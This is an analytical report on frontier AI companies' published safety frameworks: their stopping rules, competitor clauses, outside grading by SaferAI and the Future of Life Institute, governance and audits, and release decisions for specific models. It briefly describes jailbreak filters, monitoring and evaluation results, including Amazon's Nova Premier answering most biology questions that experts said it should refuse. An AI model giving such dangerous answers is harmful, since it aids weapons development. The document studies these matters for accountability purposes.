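Microsoft has the plainest stopping rule. If it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until its methods can handle the risk. The company repeated the rule in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI developers describe their practices. G42's rule is almost as plain but has two parts. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause work on the model's capabilities if it can't achieve the required security.

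That division reflects two different dangers. Outside attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, so weak refusals are a reason to delay release, while weak security is a reason to stop building. Anthropic follows the same logic. If it can't implement the required safeguards immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may approve temporary measures that give the same level of assurance. Failing that, Anthropic will replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem is security. It will also pause training of any model at least as capable until it meets the security standard. Anthropic says these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because temporary measures are available.

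OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before outside deployment, but OpenAI can keep developing it if security is adequate. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In biology, a model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention.

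No such standard existed in April 2025, so the rule as written would have automatically stopped development once a model reached the Critical threshold. That is one of the strictest provisions in any framework. However, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold, so the rule might change before it applied.

OpenAI's rule is most likely to matter at the High level, where its effect depends on what "sufficiently" means. AI Lab Watch's critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new version clearly better than the old one but objects that it generally doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without that, it concludes, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair for the High rule but too harsh for the Critical one. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive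 designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

Anthropic's standard is somewhat more definite. It requires red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, but it sets no pass mark.

Google DeepMind has the loosest stopping rule of the early companies and doesn't promise to halt. It describes when it will consider a risk acceptable, but introduces the conditions with "if, for example", so the list is incomplete. It makes safeguards against misuse a condition of outside deployment but not of further development. Security is relevant to both, but the framework only recommends security levels, and the company may "otherwise assess" that weaker security is adequate. Its firmest promise is not to deploy a model externally until "the appropriate governance function" has approved a written argument that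 the safeguards are adequate.

Meta will stop development if a model reaches the Critical level and the company can't mitigate the risk. During the pause, its staff investigate whether any other barrier would prevent the catastrophe. If they find one, Meta updates the framework with new scenarios and assesses the model again. This is a reasonable way to handle a badly drawn threshold, since completing one scenario might not be enough to cause mass harm. It also means that Meta may respond to a model crossing a threshold by revising the threshold. At the High level, the rule is "Do not release" until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

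Amazon promises not to deploy a model until appropriate safeguards are in place, but makes no equivalent promise about development. xAI's deployment limits imply that it will not release a model that exceeds them. If a running system threatened a catastrophe, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", but it does not commit to doing so.

The companies that published first don't always have the stronger rules. The rules Microsoft and G42 wrote after the Seoul summit are more definite than those of Google DeepMind, which published its first framework before the summit.

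### When a rival has already released the danger

A marginal-risk clause lets a company take account of what competitors' models already make possible. The argument for such a clause is that if dangerous help is freely available elsewhere, a company that withholds its own model loses customers and may prevent very little harm. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about safeguards in general. It thinks some of them have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

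If one company releases a poorly protected model, a second can cite it as a reason to relax its own safeguards, and a third can cite both. Each step looks small, but together they could steadily weaken safeguards across the industry. A company's comparison of its model with a competitor's may also be wrong, because two models with similar test scores can differ in reliability, price or ease of use, and the company making the comparison wants to release its product.

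All three early companies have a marginal-risk clause, but the conditions differ widely, and OpenAI sets the most. It "could adjust" its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Because OpenAI can't match or undercut the other developer's safeguards, the clause limits how far competition can push its own down.

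OpenAI's document lets rivals' models affect its decisions in a second way, though. When the Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies. The document does not require OpenAI to announce when it does so. OpenAI could therefore give a rival's model some weight without formally lowering its standards.

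Anthropic put its clause in a footnote. If another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses "a serious risk for the world", Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it sets no minimum for the lowered safeguards. The footnote is in the passage on changing the policy, which requires board approval, so Anthropic would presumably need that approval to use it. Anthropic has since replaced this version of the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

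Google DeepMind compares its models with other companies' models as part of its normal assessment. It says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The company does not require itself to announce that it has relied on this reasoning or to stay ahead of the rival. It may also match its security to what others apply to similar models. Meta and Amazon go further by building the comparison into the threshold, so they may never have to decide whether to make an exception.

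### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a company has built a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. A rival's public model, released in 2025 with weak safeguards, already gives them the same help. Everyone in the company accepts both facts. The 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and G42 would lead to different decisions.

Under Anthropic's version 2.2, staff would compare the model with online resources from 2023. The rival's model came later, so it would not be part of the comparison. If meaningful help is also significant help, the model is over the threshold, and if staff aren't sure, they must treat it as over. Before release, Anthropic would need protection against persistent attempts at misuse and security against most thieves other than states that target it specifically. It would also have to check that the model hadn't reached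 the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. The rival's conduct could become relevant only after that, and only if Anthropic decided to use the footnote and accepted the political obligations that come with it.

OpenAI's version 2 compares the model with tools from 2021. If the model's help is enough for novices to create the threat, the facts match the High threshold almost word for word. OpenAI could keep developing the model under suitable security controls, but couldn't deploy it outside the company until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. The Safety Advisory Group could consider the rival's release when deciding what is sufficient. OpenAI could also lower the required safeguards themselves, but it would have to say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

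Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model whose capabilities a rival already offers isn't at the Critical level, because it doesn't uniquely enable anything. The High level is harder to apply, because it covers a model that gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out. If Meta measures uplift against what the rival already offers, there is none, and the model falls to the Moderate level, where safeguards depend on the test results and the release strategy. If Meta measures uplift against a world without such models, the risk is High and the model stays unreleased until safeguards reduce it. A model that fully enables the scenario, but isn't the only one to do so, fits neither the High definition nor the Critical one, so Meta's staff would have to decide what to do with it.

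Under G42's framework, also from February 2025, the staff would ask whether the model enables a person with introductory biology to develop a weapon. If the model's help counts as enabling, G42 would need safeguards that prevent even a determined user from reliably getting weapons advice, and security that makes theft by a malicious group highly unlikely. It would have to restrict deployment if it lacked the safeguards, and pause development if it lacked the security. Neither the threshold nor the stopping rule refers to rivals. The screening rule wouldn't help either, because it compares the model with one that is definitively below the threshold, and the rival's model isn't.

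Now suppose the rival withdraws its model a month later. Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 would classify their models as before. Meta's model might then be the only one that enables the scenario, and so reach the level at which Meta has to stop development. If Meta had already published the weights, it could not take them back.

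## What outside graders found, including on accountability

METR's nine elements show whether a framework covers a subject, but not how thoroughly. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tried to measure thoroughness in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) by scoring the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. In the March 2026 version, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

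### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI took its criteria from a model framework that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Three of the study's six authors also helped write that model. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
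- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and the checks on whether they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

The graders scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

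Amazon's score for known risks shows how the graders calculated their scores. Its framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but leaves out other risks that researchers often discuss, such as manipulation and loss of control. The graders gave it 25% for coverage and 0% for justifying the omissions, because it offers no justification. The two criteria have equal weight, so Amazon gets 13% for known risks, a category that makes up 40% of its score for risk identification.

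One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. For every score, the team published its reasoning, the passages it relied on, and a suggested improvement, so readers who disagree can see exactly where.

| Company | Early or later framework | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
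|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | Early | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | Later | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | Later | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | Early | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | Later | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | Later | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | Later | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
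| NVIDIA | Later | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | Later | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | Later | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | Later | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | All twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Average | Early three | 29% | 32% | 35% | 23% | 27% |
| Average | Later nine | 16% | 19% | 16% | 15% | 13% |
| Best practices combined | All twelve | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

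### How large the early companies' lead is

The three early frameworks average 29% in Stelling and colleagues' scores and the nine later ones average 16%, though the researchers don't make this comparison themselves. The early group averages higher on every dimension. Its lead is largest in risk treatment (35% against 16%) and smallest in risk analysis (23% against 15%).

Most of the lead comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind scored 20%, which is much closer to the later companies' average than to Anthropic's or OpenAI's score, and lower than both G42 and Meta. In governance it ranks tenth of the twelve, behind seven of the later companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks months before Google DeepMind did, so experience may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it because G42 and Meta started later still.

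The later group also includes several companies that don't build the most advanced models and might have less reason to write a detailed policy. The study counts two of the later companies, Meta and xAI, among the five leading developers, and they average 18.5%. So the early companies are still well ahead among leading developers.

SaferAI graded later revisions of all three early frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's, so its scores don't measure how good those frameworks were before Seoul. The originals would not necessarily have scored lower, because some earlier versions had provisions that would have earned extra marks, including safety drills at OpenAI.

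SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, and discloses this. Advice from the graders would presumably raise a company's score. Leaving G42 out lowers the later companies' average only from 16% to 15%, so the conflict of interest doesn't affect the overall comparison much. It matters more for the claim that a later company outscored Google DeepMind, although Meta, as well as G42, did so, by one point.

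A one-point difference means very little here, because the study's main tables, which supply the figures above, don't always match its text. For example, the tables give OpenAI 35% for governance, but the discussion gives 39%. For G42, the tables give 38% and the discussion gives 42%. An appendix has slightly different totals. The discrepancies don't change which companies are at the top or bottom, but they are large enough to reorder those in the middle.

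### What the best practices add up to

The study calculates that a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the study's combined score for risk analysis seems too low. That score is 28%, the same as OpenAI's, but Meta did better than OpenAI on some of the risk analysis criteria, so the best practices of both companies together should score higher than either company alone. The scores and weights in the appendix imply about 39% for risk analysis and about 54% overall.

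The gap is widest in governance, where the companies' best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is mainly a failure to adopt existing practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which an AI company could copy. In risk analysis, the methods themselves may be missing, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The distinction is persuasive, since scientific uncertainty is a good reason to leave a number out of a threshold but doesn't stop a company from naming the person who decides whether to release a model.

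Early and later frameworks share some weaknesses. No company scored above 10% for a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. None states how likely a severe harm would have to be before the company considered it unacceptable. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but gives no probability. The median score for measures against loss of control over a model is 6%, because most companies that address the problem describe research they hope to do.

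On other subjects, such as security, a later company is clearly ahead. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to how it secures its models, including the encryption standards, and scored 74% for security measures. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40% each, and xAI and Naver scored 0%.

### Who decides whether to release a model

The third of the five tests is whether a framework names the people who decide and the people who check. The table shows what six companies' frameworks provide. Anthropic's entries combine version 2.2 with version 3.2 (April 2026), and Google DeepMind's reflect version 3.1 (also April 2026).

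| Company | Who decides | Who advises or can object | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see the reports | Outside review of procedures, about once a year |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group advises; a board committee can reverse decisions | Outside security audits for High-capability models |
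| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Nobody named | No audit described |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board | Executive committee also sees test results | Internal audits and a yearly external audit |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | No dedicated committee | Internal audit |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | Future AI Center and a working group | No firm commitment |

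Google DeepMind fails the test. Its framework says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't say who holds them, although an earlier version named three internal councils. The company may well satisfy paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, which requires it to assign roles but doesn't require it to publish them. Still, if it released a model that had crossed one of its thresholds, outsiders wouldn't know who was responsible for the decision.

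Naver has almost the opposite problem, because its framework makes clear who is responsible for the final decision but does almost nothing to constrain it. The decision belongs to the board or the board's risk committee, which is unusually senior. SaferAI gave Naver 90% for board oversight, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below. But Naver sets no capability thresholds, so its directors would have to decide without any published description of what makes a model too dangerous.

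G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. It receives detailed test results at least every six months. SaferAI found no other company with a committee of managers dedicated to these risks. But all four members are executives, so they may find it harder than outside directors to challenge the chief executive.

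Microsoft gave the fullest public account of its governance of any company in the study. It delegates decisions to senior executives designated as responsible for particular risks. It also shows how the framework fits into its existing procedures, which include reviewing the framework every six months.

### Advisers, risk officers and boards

OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group taking part. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and reverse the decision. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% each for the advisory group and the board committee.

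The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index was less impressed, and the index recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group. That would be a big change, because it would make an advisory body the decision-maker, and many well-run organisations let executives reject expert advice. The board committee is probably the more important protection, but it can correct a bad decision only if it learns about it in time. Requiring OpenAI to tell the committee whenever leadership overrules the group would therefore be a smaller change that achieves much of the same purpose.

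Anthropic is the only company in SaferAI's study with a senior officer whose job is to run the safety framework. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions, oversees the policy's implementation and whether it has enough resources, and receives reports of non-compliance. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this officer is supposed to make decisions or challenge them. This ambiguity is a weakness because someone who has approved a release isn't well placed to check that decision.

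Anthropic also consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, about changes to the policy. Under version 2.2, the trust received deployment decisions, and the safeguards reports behind them, before the company went ahead. Version 3.2 requires both the trust and the board to explicitly approve a decision to proceed if a comparison with competitors "plays a major role" in it. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because the pressure to relax safeguards is likely to be strongest when a rival has already done so.

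Meta's governance has become clearer since SaferAI graded it at 15%. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2026 version of Meta's framework has the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether to approve a model, and requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Outsiders now know whom to hold responsible. But the Chief AI Officer also oversees the whole testing and mitigation process, and a panel member objected that the board has no power over deployment.

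xAI does the reverse. Its August 2025 framework promises to assign an owner to each major risk, but doesn't say who decides whether to deploy a model. A risk owner without a say over deployment could identify a danger and still be unable to stop the release.

### What the auditors would check

G42 makes the firmest promise on audits. It commits to independent internal audits and to an external audit every year to verify compliance with its framework. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could establish that Anthropic ran its tests on schedule and that the right people signed the report, but not whether the tests were any good or the signatories reached a reasonable conclusion. G42's audits may have the same limitation, since a company can comply with a policy that doesn't control the risk.

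OpenAI's framework calls for independent security audits of its controls for High-capability models, and for outside testing of its safeguards when OpenAI considers it necessary. It doesn't provide for an audit of whether OpenAI followed the framework as a whole. Microsoft says its "independent internal audit" covers the framework, but doesn't specify whether the auditors assess risks or only paperwork. Google DeepMind doesn't describe any audit.

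All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A company could therefore receive a critical report from an expert evaluator it hired and give the public only a favourable summary, without breaking any promise in its framework.

### Whether staff can report a breach

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken its own rules. Anthropic's version 2.2 has the most detailed protections that Stelling and colleagues describe. Staff can report non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and to let complaints about that officer go to the board. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising an employer, in a way that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

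Microsoft offers anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation through channels it already had. OpenAI's framework mentions a policy on raising concerns, but doesn't itself promise protection from retaliation. Google DeepMind and Naver got no credit for this.

The Future of Life Institute looked beyond the frameworks and found that only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed some details in other ways. Even the better policies contained very little about how the company would investigate a report. The panel also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't match their policies, and criticised Meta most sharply because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

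### Why smaller developers sometimes come first

On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers, which the study defines as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42 earned one of these top scores for its risk committee, and Microsoft earned another for its internal audit. NVIDIA did best on risk culture, partly because it promises regular safety drills. Even Cohere, last overall, came first for explaining how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity.

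Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the leading developers could learn from practices that others have already worked out. The other is that companies with less advanced models face less pressure to keep their commitments, so ambitious promises are easier for them to make.

The first explanation fits Microsoft quite well. Its internal auditors and reporting channels existed before the framework, so it could cite oversight that was already in place. The second explanation is harder to rule out for G42, whose committee and audits are specific to frontier AI. G42 promised annual external audits in February 2025 and should have completed at least one by now, and a published result would be much better evidence than the promise.

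### What the Future of Life Institute's panel made of them

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Staff compiled evidence from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, weighting the indicators as they chose. Staff averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

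The framework domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, but the panel decided the grades. The two assessments are therefore only partly independent, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the panel had chosen its own criteria. The governance domain in the table below covers company structure and whistleblowing, and is different from SaferAI's governance dimension.

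| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Published a framework? | Framework grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C- |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

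All three early companies have better framework grades than the two later ones in the index. The panel praised Anthropic's detailed thresholds and outside reviews, though members objected that the leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

Among companies without a framework, those that signed in Seoul did no better than those that didn't. Signatories Z.ai and Mistral got a D- and an F respectively, as did non-signatories Alibaba and DeepSeek. The panel gave companies a little credit for signing safety commitments of any kind, but one member dismissed these as "generic". The evidence sheet for this domain mentioned the Seoul pledge under Mistral, but for Z.ai it listed only the Chinese industry commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek have also signed those, so they can't explain why DeepSeek did worse than the other two Chinese companies. The more likely reason is that Z.ai and Alibaba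 have dedicated safety teams, for which the panel gave them some credit.

xAI's D is more surprising, because it is only one step above the grade of two companies that have published nothing. xAI has a framework with numerical limits, some of them more precise than any of Anthropic's. But panel members pointed out that it names no decision-maker and has no advisory or audit body, and they considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" as a result. On this view, publishing a document adds very little if nobody has to act on it.

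### Why the graders disagree

Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and The Midas Project also gave Anthropic its highest grade. Graders agree less on the order below that. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, which scores safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

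Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only what the frameworks promise, while other graders also count work such as safety research and model cards. A company with a weak framework and a strong research programme will do better under the broader approach. Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could cause harm and about monitoring it after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language.

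That explains AI Lab Watch's scores and the index's overall grades. It explains less fully the index's framework grades, which are supposed to cover the same ground as SaferAI's. The panel considered newer versions of both frameworks, which may account for part of the difference. Its members could also give more weight to what they thought most important. They credited Google DeepMind for tying its thresholds to security levels devised by RAND, a research organisation, and marked Meta down on chemical and biological risks. SaferAI had the two companies only a point apart, so a few such judgements would be enough to reverse their order.

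The two scales also shouldn't be converted into each other. Anthropic's 34% measures its distance from an ideal based on mature industries, while its B- is an average of expert opinions, so the same company can get a score that sounds like a failure and a grade that sounds respectable.

### Objections to the standards

One objection to SaferAI's study is that it holds a young industry to the standards of aviation and nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural at this stage and calls its benchmark aspirational. Its best reply is that existing company frameworks, taken together, already contain enough to score 51%. Nobody has shown that the rest is achievable, though, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for the whole gap between its 34% and 100%.

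The scores also depend on judgement. Reasonable graders could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and the authors chose the weights themselves. The study says that no company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, and none scored above 10% on this. That looks particularly debatable, because xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions answered appears to be such a target. It may be a poor one, but the study generally tries to assess whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good.

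Under that approach, a company could score well for thresholds it had set far too high, or for hiring an auditor who lacked the relevant expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that public scoring might encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. A grader who rewards good documents could therefore encourage symbolic compliance. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) warns that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed", so a high score for wording doesn't guarantee careful conduct. Conversely, a company with good private procedures but a short public document would score badly.

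The index uses more evidence of conduct, but its grades depend on companies' official reports being truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production, and suggests using them to compare how companies govern themselves. Some of the index's standards are also political. One indicator, outside the framework domain, is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. People who oppose such a ban can reasonably discount the overall grade and still take the framework grade seriously.

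A deeper objection is that a framework may mainly be a tool for a company to learn how to manage new risks. In that case, flexible wording is useful, and rigid promises could distort the company's assessments by giving staff a reason to avoid an inconvenient conclusion. Stelling and colleagues take this argument seriously. They conclude that the current documents suit internal experimentation better than external accountability, but they don't say which purpose should come first. The Seoul signatories had already partly answered that question when they promised to be accountable and to show publicly how they had met their commitments. They can fairly dispute how SaferAI weights its criteria, but they would find it much harder to argue that outsiders shouldn't grade their frameworks on accountability.

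## What companies did when they released models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Neither company was sure its model had crossed a capability threshold, but both acted as if it had. These are probably the clearest cases of a safety framework affecting a release.

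### Acting before the evidence was in

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The baseline, ASL-2, included training a model to refuse requests for help with dangerous weapons and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed it. It called the decision proactive and wrote that the policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". But under the policy, that uncertainty alone required ASL-3, so Anthropic was probably complying with its framework rather than going beyond it. The rule was useful because without it, someone could have argued that an inconclusive result justified an ordinary release.

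The main new safeguard was a set of automated filters that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons content. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's defences through a long series of questions, and offered rewards to people who found such methods. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that a slow connection should give staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary, and the public had to rely on the company's own account of how well the security worked.

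Anthropic had started on the protections before it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require ASL-3, but the company expected that a later one might. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept it at ASL-2, so the level depended on what each model could do. The new filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, drawbacks that a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to accept.

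OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published the same day, treats the launch as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk.

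The system card gives good reasons for the uncertainty. A model that can browse the web may find test answers online and appear more capable than it is, but the tests may also have missed some of its abilities. OpenAI's framework leaves such cases to judgement, so the company could probably have defended a lower rating.

Once a company rates a model High, it has to argue that its safeguards work, because it can no longer argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Outsiders will find the argument about safeguards harder to check. A company can publish a test score fairly safely, but a full account of how its safeguards fail would help attackers.

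High ratings soon became common. OpenAI gave one to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system. In August 2026 OpenAI rated two new GPT-5.6 models High in both biology and cybersecurity, and made them available across ChatGPT, including to free users. A High rating determines which safeguards a model needs but doesn't prevent its public release.

### Amazon's two evaluations

Among the later adopters, Amazon has the most detailed public record of applying its framework to a model. The framework requires the company to assess every model against three thresholds before release. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (July 2025), Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues reported the results for Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, and found it safe to release.

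The biology results were more worrying than that conclusion suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, asked the model 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. The model refused 17% of them, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 (61%) of the questions that experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Three specialists scored each answer, and the direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

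Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. That may well be right, because a model crosses the threshold only if it enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and accurate answers alone don't do that. But Amazon hadn't said beforehand what result would have been sufficient. A model that accurately answers most of the questions it should refuse also seems to need better safeguards, whether or not it crosses the threshold. Krishna and colleagues promised more rigorous studies for later models but reported no change to Nova Premier in response to the biology test.

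METR reviewed the evidence on automated AI research and agreed that the model was below the threshold. It rescored the model's work on six engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or performed materially worse than the reference version. However, Amazon's content filters were on during some of the trials, and METR recommended repeating certain tests without them. The filters also stopped the model from finishing an exploit in one of the cybersecurity exercises. Capability thresholds are meant to apply to what a model could do if someone removed its protections, so results obtained with the filters on may understate the danger.

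The evaluation also doesn't make clear whether the public had these results when the model came out. Krishna and colleagues don't give a release date, and they write that outside reviewers agreed the model "remains safe for public release".

The next evaluation was better. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) described a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the overall CBRN threshold, but found that it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by adding filters and increasing its monitoring of those subjects.

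This is good evidence that Amazon's process can change a product. An outside evaluator found a specific problem, Amazon acted on it even though the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and the public learned about both. Amazon had also kept its promise to make the studies more rigorous. Its account would be more useful if it showed how large the radiological improvement was and whether the new filters reduced it.

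### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but didn't make the model generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a few partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

This was a much stronger restriction than the one on Opus 4, but Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This safety framework did apply to the model, and Anthropic assessed the model for risks from biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but those assessments were not the reason for holding it back.

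The framework probably helped by giving Anthropic the staff and testing routines to notice the danger, but it didn't dictate the decision to hold the model back. That decision, the company's most dramatic act of restraint, probably depended on its goodwill. Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its policy, and nothing in the policy would require it to make the same choice again.

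Models had become harder to assess. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of the tests with objective scores, so Anthropic relied more on trends and on reports from staff who had used the model. The model's progress was faster than the previous trend, which could have meant that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes and concluded that the model was below the automated-research threshold, though it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outsiders could do little to check this judgement because it rested partly on staff impressions.

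### Stronger safeguards just below a threshold

The first Anthropic model to surpass Mythos Preview came in two forms. Claude Fable 5, released to the general public on 9 June 2026, had additional safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, intended for a small group of vetted partners, was the same model with some of those safeguards removed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and applied protections including real-time filters and security for the weights. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment"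 than for earlier models.

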